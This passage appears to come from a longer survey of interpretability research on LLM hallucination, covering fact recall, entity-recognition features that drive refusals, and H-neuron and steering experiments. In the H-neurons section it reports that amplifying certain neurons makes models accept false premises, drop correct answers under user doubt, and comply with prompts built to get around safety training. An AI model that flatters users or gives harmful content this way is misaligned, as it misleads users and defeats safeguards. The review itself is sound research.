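Sorting errors by the facts a model has stored doesn't show where in the network they arise. A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace may never have retrieved Honolulu, or it may have retrieved both cities and picked the wrong one. When a model invents a birthplace for Brenda Johnston, it has nothing to retrieve, and its mistake may be answering at all. A model given a document can also answer from stored facts instead. Recalling a fact, deciding whether to answer and using a supplied text are different computations. If one can fail while the others work, hallucination has several causes inside the network, even if one probe can detect all the resulting errors.

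### How a model recalls a fact

Before a model can add attributes to a name, it has to combine the name's parts. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "Michael" alone could refer to many people, so attention heads in early layers copy information from it to "Jordan", the last token of the name. Feed-forward layers then add stored attributes there, such as basketball and Chicago, a step researchers call enrichment. Later attention heads carry the relevant attribute to the end of the prompt, and the model answers "basketball".

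*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found a sequence like this in two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues patched activations from prompts about well-known entities into prompts about unknown ones and measured how far the output moved towards the answer for the well-known entity. The pattern was similar for basketball players, films, cities and songs. In the smaller model, two of the attention heads that carry attributes to the end of the sentence are in layers 18 and 20.

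A fault at each step would have different effects:

- If the model combines the name wrongly, it may retrieve facts about someone with a similar name.
- If enrichment adds little, the model has only the rest of the sentence to go on and picks a likely sport.
- If enrichment works but the later heads barely read the name, the model may pick the same likely sport, even though the right one is available at an earlier token.
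- If the heads carry over several attributes and the wrong one ends up strongest, the answer has a real connection to the person, like "Chicago" for Obama.

A model can produce the same output whether it lacks a fact or has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it, and researchers can tell these two failures apart only by looking at the model's activations.

Some questions require a model to recall two facts in sequence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found that features for Texas were active on the way to the answer, alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", because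 the later steps correctly found the capital of the wrong state. An early fault can therefore produce a confident error even when the later steps work normally. Lindsey and colleagues also cite earlier research in which two-step recall failed because the second step began too late, when the remaining layers lacked knowledge that earlier layers had.

### Early faults and late faults

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to sort factual errors by the stage at which they arise. They collected about 80,000 incomplete sentences, each with a single right answer, such as "The capital city of France is", and gave them to three older open models, Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B.

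They used the logit lens to check whether the right answer appeared during enrichment. This technique ranks every token in the vocabulary by passing an intermediate output straight to the network's final step, skipping the remaining layers. They applied it to each layer's feed-forward output at the last token of the subject. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of tokens (the top 320 for Llama-2) in at least one layer, they treated enrichment as successful and called the error an extraction hallucination. Otherwise they called it an enrichment hallucination.

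| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Share of errors from enrichment | 22% | 30% | 67% |
| Share of errors from extraction | 78% | 70% | 33% |

Nearly all the correctly answered questions passed the 1% test, so it does measure something about recall. But the test is lenient. If a token's rank were random and varied independently across 32 layers, the token would have a 28% chance (1 − 0.99³²) of reaching the top 1% at least once. The layers aren't independent, so the true chance may be lower, but common names such as "London" could also rank highly for many subjects. Some errors classed as extraction hallucinations may therefore be cases where the model never retrieved the answer.

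The differences between the models are also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more enrichment errors because it lacks general knowledge, but GPT-J was slightly more accurate than Pythia. Perhaps the logit lens works less well on GPT-J's early layers. The researchers acknowledge that the lens is only approximate, particularly in early layers.

To look for causes, they then added random noise to the subject's name, kept the cases where this moved the model towards the right answer, and exchanged individual outputs between the noisy run and the original one. In enrichment errors, most of the outputs with a large effect came from low feed-forward layers at the subject's tokens. In extraction errors, they came mainly from attention in the upper layers, just before the answer.

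This experiment shows where differences between the two runs affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the upper attention heads are faulty. It added noise to the name and left the heads' weights unchanged, so any improvement in the heads' output came from the different information they received. A late output also carries the results of earlier steps, so copying it from a successful run can correct an error wherever it began. The better evidence for a late fault is that the early outputs had less effect on extraction errors.

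The measured properties of the two groups also leave it unclear whether they are distinct kinds of error. Yu and colleagues measured how strongly each subject was associated with the right and wrong answers, using the model's input vectors for these words. In extraction errors, the average association was 1.17 for the right answer and 1.69 for the wrong one. In enrichment errors, the averages were 0.47 and 0.81. The associations were stronger in extraction errors, which makes these errors resemble the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues later described. But the wrong answer had the stronger association in both groups, so the groups could also be two ends of a single scale of how much the model has stored about the subject.

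Noise failed to correct enrichment errors 86% of the time and extraction errors 45% of the time. The way errors are labeled could explain part of this gap, because an error counts as extraction only if the right answer was already prominent somewhere in the network. The paper's text describes the models as less certain when they make enrichment errors, but its figures for uncertainty are slightly higher for extraction errors (4.76) than for enrichment errors (4.54).

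Comparing two existing repair methods gives more independent evidence. MEND edits a model's weights to insert right answers, while DoLa changes how the model chooses each token by contrasting the predictions of late and early layers. Yu and colleagues tested both on reworded versions of questions the models had got wrong. On Natural Questions, MEND was 34% to 40% accurate and DoLa 17% to 27%. On TruthfulQA, the order was reversed in all three models, with DoLa at 38% to 47% and MEND at 25% to 34%. We would expect this if Natural Questions mostly exposes missing knowledge and TruthfulQA mostly exposes a failure to choose between plausible answers. However, the difference in format could also have reversed the order, because the models had to write their own answers to Natural Questions, whereas on TruthfulQA the researchers compared the probabilities of answers they supplied.

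### Several paths to one fact

A model can get a fact wrong even when no component is broken in the sense used by Yu and colleagues, who describe a component as either working or broken. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, studies what individual neurons contribute to recall. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Researchers can examine that vector to see which words it makes more likely.

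One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It does the same in an unrelated prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

They also tested which neurons had to be switched off to make the model get a fact wrong. It usually took many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that models recall facts through several interpretable paths.

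Suppose, as a simplified example, that ten neurons each add 0.6 to the score for "Honolulu", for a total of 6, while "Chicago" gets 4 from other sources. Switching off three of the neurons leaves Honolulu ahead, with 4.2. Switching off a fourth lowers it to 3.6, and the model wrongly answers "Chicago". The same error would occur if Honolulu's score stayed at 6 but the wording of the prompt raised Chicago's to 6.5.

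In this example, the first error looks like weak enrichment and the second like poor extraction, but both come from the same comparison between two totals. A real error could combine a fairly weak right answer with a fairly strong wrong one, and then the question of which stage failed may have no answer. The neuron experiments don't show how often this happens, because they disrupt the model's recall of facts it would otherwise get right.

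A model can also store a fact that it can't access. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the information instead of removing it. Those models were deliberately trained to forget, so the result doesn't show that ordinary hallucinations arise the same way. But it does mean that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model hasn't stored the right one.

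### The decision to answer

A model that fails to recall a fact can still avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for the features that influence this decision. They asked Gemma 2 about players, films, cities and songs listed in Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

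They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the activation at the last token of each name into features. For each feature, they calculated

separation score = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active),

and did the reverse to find features for unknown names. A feature that was active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. They calculated the score separately for each type of entity and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest, which ruled out features that recognised only basketball players, for instance.

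The best features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types. In the smaller model, the known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Next, the researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of them. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could cause a hallucination. For example, the unsteered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when this feature was added. Adding the unknown-entity feature also made the model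 decline a question about a well-known player.

Ferrando and colleagues ran the same procedure with ten random features as a control. But the steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations they were added to, so the experiment shows what the features can make the model do, but not how much they normally influence it. A second experiment gives better evidence of their normal influence. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of the network could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

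The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, before Google trained it to decline questions. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal of familiarity to the new behaviour of declining them. This fits the finding by Cheang and colleagues that a model trained to refuse some questions about obscure people also refuses others.

The same features that influence whether the model declines also affect how much information about a name reaches the answer. The heads that carry attributes to the end of the sentence attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-entity feature increased it. That would help explain why blocking attention to the name made little difference to the errors that Cheang and colleagues call unassociated, since the model may already have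 been using little information from the name.

A model can recognise a name without having the fact needed to answer a question about it. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for features that predict wrong answers among questions the model didn't decline. In Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model, the best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model had written any of its answer. In ordinary text, this feature is active in passages about undisclosed information, such as a report of a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It may represent missing information more generally, but at 0.73 it misses many errors or raises many false alarms.

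### A famous name, an unknown name and a half-known one

Lindsey and colleagues traced in more detail how recognition affects the decision to answer. They built a replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons of the feed-forward layers. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features raise or lower each other and the output. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and they tested it by changing the same features in that model.

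The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. When the prompt was the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. When the prompt was a user's question about which sport he plays, it apologised and said it had no definite record of such a sports figure. The model had no information to recall in either case, so missing knowledge alone doesn't determine whether it hallucinates.

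In the question format, the apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so the model tends to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names increase this tendency.

Michael Jordan's name activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes output words such as "Hypothetical".

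The most informative example is a question about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. When asked to name one of his papers, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. The known-answer features were inactive for Batson. Several of them were active for Karpathy, although more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to name a Karpathy paper too.

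A simple sum captures the idea:

tendency to decline = d + u − k,

where d is the default, u the contribution of an unfamiliar name and k the suppression from a recognised one. Suppose that the model declines whenever the sum is above zero, and that d is 2. For Batkin, u might be 1 and k might be 0, giving 3, so the model declines. For Jordan, u might be 0 and k might be 4, giving −2, so it answers. For Karpathy, k might be 2.5, giving −0.5, and the model still answers. Lowering k to 1 raises the sum to 1, and the model declines. These numbers are invented, but they show the weakness of such a circuit. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the model can recall one of Karpathy's papers.

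Two things therefore determine what happens: whether the model recognises the name and whether it has the requested detail.

| | Has the detail | Lacks the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the name | Correct answer (Jordan) | Hallucination (Karpathy) |
| Doesn't recognise the name | Unnecessary refusal | Justified refusal (Batkin, Batson) |

The table simplifies the Karpathy case, because Lindsey and colleagues don't report testing whether the model can name one of his papers under a different prompt. If it can, the error is partly a failure of recall, and the model named a paper strongly linked to his field. If it can't, any answer would have been a guess. The known-answer features would have let the model answer in either case.

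### How far to trust these circuits

Some experiments didn't fit the proposed circuit. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model decline, and Lindsey and colleagues had to change features far beyond their normal range to get interesting effects. They infer that the circuit is only part of the explanation.

The method's replacement network also doesn't reproduce the original model's activations exactly, and the researchers can't interpret the discrepancy. They take the original model's attention patterns as given and don't explain them. This matters for hallucination because Ferrando and colleagues found that recognising a name changes how much later heads attend to it, and a graph that treats attention as fixed can't show that effect.

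The examples aren't representative either. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those successes. The examples show that the mechanism exists in one model on certain prompts, but not what share of that model's hallucinations comes from misplaced recognition. Measuring that share would take a lot of work. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

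Ferrando and colleagues used different models and a different tool and also found that recognising a name discourages refusal, which makes the general idea more credible. The evidence is weaker for details such as the default inclination to decline, which was observed in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model trained to answer as often as possible might have a weaker default or none.

### When a document competes with memory

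Contextual hallucinations can involve another fault, because the model can draw on both the prompt and its training. Suppose an article in the prompt reports that a company has appointed a new chief executive, but the training text usually named her predecessor. When asked who runs the company, the model can copy the new name from the article or recall the old one. If it gives the old name, its answer is wrong even though the prompt contains the right one.

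*ReDeEP* (2024) studies this competition in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Its external context score measures how much the model uses the documents, and its parametric knowledge score measures how much the model uses knowledge stored in its weights. A regression on both scores then predicts hallucination.

A single score can mislead because the document and stored knowledge often agree. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for use of the document and 0.7 for use of stored knowledge, and another scores 0.4 and 0.5. If we looked only at stored knowledge, the first response would seem riskier. Subtracting the document score from the knowledge score gives −0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the second now seems riskier. The actual regression fits each score's weight to the data.

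*ReDeEP* reports better detection on RAGTruth and a second dataset than methods that use internal signals without separating the model's use of the document from its use of memory. Scoring whole chunks of text generally worked better than scoring single tokens. These results suggest that the balance between document and memory helps predict hallucination, but they don't establish that it causes hallucination. For example, a model might fail to find the relevant passage in the document and fall back on memory, in which case its heavy use of memory would be a consequence of the fault.

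Competition also can't explain every contextual hallucination. For the unanswerable questions in SQuAD v2, the passage contains no answer for the model to copy. If the model has no relevant memory either, an invented answer looks more like a failure to decline. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also active when the assistant says it has too little information, so they might help it decline these questions. Researchers could test this by activating the known-answer features while the model reads an unanswerable question about a passage. If it then invents an answer, the same circuit probably controls whether it declines questions about a passage and questions it must answer from memory.

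### Separate faults, or one fault at several stages?

Two faults are separable if each can occur without the other. By this standard, the best-supported distinction is between failing to recall a fact and failing to decline a question. When asked about Batkin, the model has nothing to recall and declines to answer, but it hallucinates when researchers activate the known-answer features. Steering can also make Gemma 2 decline a question about a well-known player that it would otherwise answer. In each case, the intervention changes whether the model answers without adding or deleting any stored facts.

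However, the two computations are not independent, because the entity features influence both. If a model wrongly treats an unknown name as known, it may attend more to the name and be less likely to decline to answer. The answer could then contain details about an unrelated person with a similar name. A researcher might record an extraction error and a missing refusal, although both came from the same recognition mistake.

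One reason to separate the use of documents from recall is that either can fail without the other. In the vaccine example, a model that correctly names the manufacturer when the article doesn't has recalled a fact but departed from its source. Improving its recall would not prevent that error. A model can also give the wrong birthplace for Obama when it has no document to draw on.

Even if the tasks are distinct, the network may use some of the same parts for both. When a model gives a wrong name despite a document that contradicts it, the name presumably comes from the same stored associations that can produce errors when there is no document. If so, weakening the association between a company and its former chief executive should prevent some errors of both kinds. Making the model rely more on documents would help only when there is one. A study could apply both interventions to the same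 facts, with and without a document.

The distinction between enrichment and extraction has the weakest support. Yu and colleagues note that poor enrichment inevitably hampers extraction, because the later heads have less information to select from. Their two groups also depend on a lenient cut-off. Shone and Dunlap found several paths, which makes it plausible that a fact can be partly retrieved. Many errors may lie on a continuum from unknown people, about whom the model retrieves almost nothing, to famous people, for whom a strong wrong association outweighs the right one.

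Researchers could test this with errors despite knowledge (HK+), where the same model gives the right answer under another prompt. They could copy the activation at the name from the successful run into the failed one. If the answer becomes correct, the fault probably lay in enrichment or earlier. If it stays wrong, that would point to a later fault, because either the name already carried what the model needed or the failed prompt prevents later heads from using it. The test can't be used when the model gets the fact wrong under every prompt, since there is no successful run to copy from.

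Even clearly separate faults could produce a common signal near the end of the network. Whether the model names the wrong sport for Batkin or the wrong paper for Karpathy, the wrong answer has to score higher than the alternatives, and a probe on a late layer could respond to how small the margin was. A probe on the name itself could detect that Batkin is unfamiliar, but it would tend to miss the Karpathy error because the model recognises him.

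## Does changing the signal remove the hallucination?

A probe can detect hallucinations from a signal that doesn't cause them. Suppose an unfamiliar name has two separate effects on a network. Later layers receive little information about the person, and one neuron becomes more active, although nothing later in the network uses its output. That neuron's activity will predict invented birthplaces very well, but switching it off won't prevent any, because the model still has no birthplace to recall.

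An intervention can also fail even when the signal does cause hallucinations. If ten neurons carry the same signal and later layers add up their outputs, switching off one neuron removes only a tenth of the total. So neither a good detector nor a single failed intervention is enough to tell whether a signal is a cause or a by-product.

### What a fair test has to measure

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, recommends comparing a steering direction with random directions of the same magnitude, and chosen neurons with the same number of random neurons from the same layers. Researchers then have to test the difference between the two effects, because the effects may be too similar to tell apart even if only the chosen neurons' effect is statistically significant.

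Refusals need a separate count. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, and two interventions each halve the number of wrong answers:

| | Before | Refuses at random | Refuses selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 300 | 550 |
| Wrong | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Refused | 0 | 500 | 250 |
| Errors per question | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Errors per answer | 40% | 40% | 27% |

Huang gives the relationship between the last two rows:

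errors per question = (share of questions answered) × (errors per answer).

Refusing at random halves the errors per question only because the model answers half as many questions. The model also loses 300 correct answers this way, compared with 50 when it refuses selectively.

A method can also make a model's answers more informative but less truthful. Huang cites results for DoLa, the method that contrasts late and early layers, on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-33B. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The gain came from more answers being informative (92.4%, up from 69.0%). Whether DoLa appears to work could therefore depend on which of these figures a paper reports.

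Researchers also need to check that the model can still write fluently and do unrelated tasks. If an intervention has no effect, they need evidence that the experiment could have detected one. The test set has to contain enough hallucinations to reveal a difference. The same kind of edit should also visibly change some other behaviour, because otherwise the edit may have been too weak, or a software fault may have left the activations untouched.

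### How Gao and colleagues found the H-neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (*H-Neurons*, 2025) report that a tiny set of neurons predicts hallucination and also affects a model's behaviour. They studied six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each trivia question ten times, with some randomness. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever saying it didn't know.

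For each neuron they calculated a measure called CETT:

CETT = (length of the vector the neuron adds) / (length of the layer's whole feed-forward output).

If a neuron adds a vector of length 1 and the layer's whole output has length 20, the neuron's CETT is 0.05. CETT is more informative than the activation alone, because an active neuron may add only a very short vector. But CETT compares only lengths, so it can't show whether the neuron makes the right answer more or less likely.

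The researchers averaged each neuron's CETT over the answer tokens, which GPT-4o had marked, and separately over the remaining tokens. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong responses from the answer tokens of correct responses and the other tokens of both. This discourages the classifier from relying on neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, or throughout a wrong response.

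An L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, pushed most of the weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. Each classifier used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in the model.

The H-neuron classifiers were 70% to 84% accurate on new trivia questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons. Without retraining, the H-neuron classifiers also reached 66% to 76% on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, their accuracy ranged from 72% to 97% in five models but was only 43% in Llama-3.1-8B, below the 51% for random neurons.

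The training examples limit what these scores show. To reduce noise, Gao and colleagues chose questions that the model got either right or wrong ten times out of ten, which left out most errors on questions it can also answer correctly. The consistent errors are close to hallucination from ignorance (HK−), and the consistently correct answers are facts the model knows well, so the classifier may have learned to separate unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones.

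### What happens when the neurons are scaled up or down?

To change the model's behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activation of every H-neuron by a factor between 0 and 3. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them alone, and 3 triples their contribution. They measured four behaviours:

- accepting a false premise, for example by describing the feathers of a cat
- giving the answer in a supplied text that contradicts well-known facts
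- replacing a correct answer with a wrong one after the user expresses doubt
- giving harmful information when a prompt is designed to get around the model's safety training

All four became more common overall as the factor increased. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these figures are percentage points per unit, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased the rates by roughly 7 to 9 points on average. The rise wasn't always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, switching to a wrong answer became more common and then less common.

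Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user expects one. The results on harmful requests are the clearest evidence that the effect extends beyond hallucination, since instructions for making a weapon can be accurate.

The test with misleading texts is harder to classify because a model that follows the supplied text may state something false about the world while staying faithful to its source. If the same effect occurs in summaries, amplifying the H-neurons could make factual errors more common and contextual hallucinations rarer.

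A weaker tendency to decline would explain some of these results without a general trait of compliance. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known answers suppress the features that lead to "I can't answer", and amplified H-neurons might do something similar. That would explain why the model accepts false premises and complies with harmful requests. It wouldn't explain why a model replaces a correct answer after the user expresses doubt, because the model gives an answer both times. Over-compliance does explain that, but so does disruption, because a model whose answers become more erratic will also replace some correct answers with wrong ones.

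A random control would help separate these explanations. Gao and colleagues describe one for detection, but not for scaling. Another useful test would be to tell the model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Amplifying the neurons should then increase abstentions if they make the model more compliant, and reduce abstentions if they make it more ready to answer.

None of the four tests measures how often the model gets ordinary factual questions wrong. When selecting the neurons, though, Gao and colleagues chose the L1 penalty strength that maximised the sum of detection accuracy and the model's TriviaQA accuracy with those neurons switched off. This favours neurons the model can lose without getting worse at trivia, so stable trivia accuracy wouldn't be independent evidence that suppression is harmless. The researchers also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't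 enough for effective control.

### Do the neurons come from pretraining?

Gao and colleagues also applied each classifier, without retraining, to the base version of the same model. The classifiers still ranked wrong answers above right ones much better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.86 on trivia in the Mistral models. The signal must therefore exist before developers train a model to follow instructions.

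The researchers then ranked all neurons by how much instruction training had changed their weights, from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed). A typical group of neurons would have an average rank of about 0.5. The H-neurons averaged 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, so instruction training had changed them far less than most neurons in Mistral-Small, but only slightly less than average in some of the other models.

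This is good evidence about when the signal arises, but it makes the compliance interpretation harder to apply, because a base model only continues text and has no user to please in the usual sense. The neurons may at first indicate something simpler, such as having little stored information, and instruction training may later connect that signal to how the model treats requests. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar history for entity features, which exist in Gemma's base model and affect refusals in the chat version. A signal that predicts a behaviour also need not have the same origin as the behaviour. Kalai and colleagues' proof gives a reason to expect errors after pretraining, whichever neurons predict them.

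### Are these the only neurons that would do?

An L1 penalty can make a signal look more localised than it is. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and a classifier must give them a total weight of 1. The L1 penalty is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets 0.5, so it doesn't favour including both. If the neurons are slightly noisy, the classifier may keep whichever one fits the training examples better and drop the other. A penalty on the squared weights (L2) would be 1 for a single neuron and 0.5 for the even split, so it spreads the weight across both.

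Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked for this in two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. They followed a similar procedure but labeled whole responses. The classifier again detected hallucinations. In Gemma, its AUROC was 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. However, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the classifier hadn't selected. When the researchers refitted the classifier with an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons were among its highest-ranked ones.

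The selection also changed when they resampled the training examples. They measured this with the Jaccard similarity:

J = (neurons in both sets) / (neurons in either set).

The overlap between the sets of neurons ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. At 0.45, two sets of equal size share about 62% of their neurons.

Classifiers built on different neurons could still detect the same errors. The sets of neurons for biomedical questions and for NQ-Open shared no neurons, yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open scored 0.81 on the biomedical questions. Across all pairs of datasets, transfer scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. A small overlap between two sets of neurons is therefore poor evidence for two mechanisms, as is a small cosine between two probes.

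### From trivia to law and computer code

*H-Neurons* tested transfer only between sets of factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), two independent researchers, tested a wider range of questions in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, with 1,000 from each of six domains. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained a separate classifier for each domain, and tested each classifier on all six domains.

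The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, with a large gap in every model. Classifiers trained on code averaged only 0.585 on code, but the gap remains when code is excluded, with averages of about 0.82 within a domain and 0.59 across domains. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, so each domain needs its own detector.

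Most of their tasks, however, involve choosing a label. The model classifies the sentiment of a financial phrase, makes a moral judgment about an action, or decides whether a program has a security flaw. In the legal and science tasks, it picks from a list of possible answers. Only the trivia task requires it to recall and write down a fact. In the other tasks, a model can make a mistake, such as calling a neutral sentence positive, without inventing anything.

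The choice of tasks may also explain some stranger scores. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements, so it tended to give correct answers higher error scores than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that some neurons have opposite roles in the two domains. A simpler possibility is that the classifier detects which label the model chose. If a model says "yes" too often in one task and "no" too often in the other, its "yes" answers will be wrong more often than its "no" answers in the first task and less often in the second. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 examples.

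The classifiers transferred best between law and science, at 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to shared logical reasoning, but both tasks are multiple choice, so the classifiers may have picked up something about the format.

The selected neurons were only moderately stable when the researchers retrained the classifiers with different random seeds. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.467, or about 64% shared neurons for sets of equal size. Some differences between domains would therefore appear even if the model's errors were the same. Each classifier was also trained on only one domain, so the low transfer scores don't rule out a common signal, for the same reasons that apply to truth probes.

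With those reservations, the results are reasonably consistent. The signal carries over from one set of factual questions to another, but nobody has shown that it carries over to tasks where the model chooses a label.

### Switching the neurons off

Vaddi and Vaddi also measured the rate of wrong answers, which *H-Neurons* did not. They scaled the H-neurons for each domain in three models, using 200 new questions per domain. Switching the neurons off raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points, and scaling them up threefold lowered it by 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant. Scaling random neurons also had almost no effect.

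The average covers all six domains, so it could hide a small effect in one of them. If suppression changed the error rate on trivia by one point and did nothing elsewhere, the average would change by only 0.17 points. But a large effect on trivia would have visibly changed the average, unless changes in other domains cancelled it out. The result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' results, because a model can become more likely to accept a false premise without getting more trivia questions wrong.

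Cavus and colleagues tested 500 questions with five random seeds and report a significant causal effect, but switching off Gemma's H-neurons made the model less accurate. Its accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Doubling their activation also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, more than half the drop seen with the H-neurons. The researchers interpret their result as support for causal control beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares the suppressed model with the unmodified one, not with the random control.

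Their scoring also doesn't show why accuracy fell, because the automatic judge they describe counts refusals as incorrect. If switching off the H-neurons made Gemma decline more questions, as the compliance hypothesis predicts, accuracy would fall even if Gemma made fewer false statements.

### No corrections in 42 settings

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, steered models with a whole direction instead of selected neurons. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters and calculated the direction as the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers. They then added or subtracted it at three strengths, up to three standard deviations of the activations. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model, strength and sign.

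The researchers made each change at one layer and only at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They acknowledge that a different intervention might succeed. Their probes were also fairly weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model gave its own answer was a better detector of wrong answers. Changing a direction that barely separates right answers from wrong ones isn't a promising way to correct the wrong ones.

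But a correction rate of exactly zero is surprising even for a useless direction. Roy and colleagues report that it stayed at zero when the models chose their words with some randomness. A model that retries a question this way should sometimes get it right, as Llama did on a few trivia questions in *HACK*. The steering may have disrupted the answers too much for any to be right, or something else in the set-up may have prevented success. Roy and colleagues don't report results for a random direction or the share of answers that changed, which would help to distinguish these explanations. Their experiment shows that this edit didn't work, but it is only weak evidence that the signal has no causal role.

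### Medical questions

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used better controls when they tested three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of medical questions. Their probes read a single layer, and 500 random neurons from that layer worked almost as well as the best choice of neurons. They conclude that the signal is spread redundantly over many neurons.

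They then steered with the neurons that had the highest CETT, with the main direction of variation, and with the difference of means. The controls included random neurons, unrelated directions and an edit of strength zero. Steering with the high-CETT neurons changed the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.0002 to 0.0096). None of the 16 comparisons between targeted steering and the controls was statistically significant, and stronger steering didn't help.

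Vankadaru and colleagues warn that some comparisons had fewer than 50 hallucinations to work with. A bigger problem is that they appear to have calculated the main detection scores from all four question sets together. Meditron, for example, got 74% of the questions in MedQA wrong, but only 5% of those in the artificial part of PubMedQA. A detector could score well just by recognising which set a question came from. The published counts are enough to work out how well:

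| Model | Probe on all four sets | Recognising the set alone | Probe on MedMCQA only | Probe on MedQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

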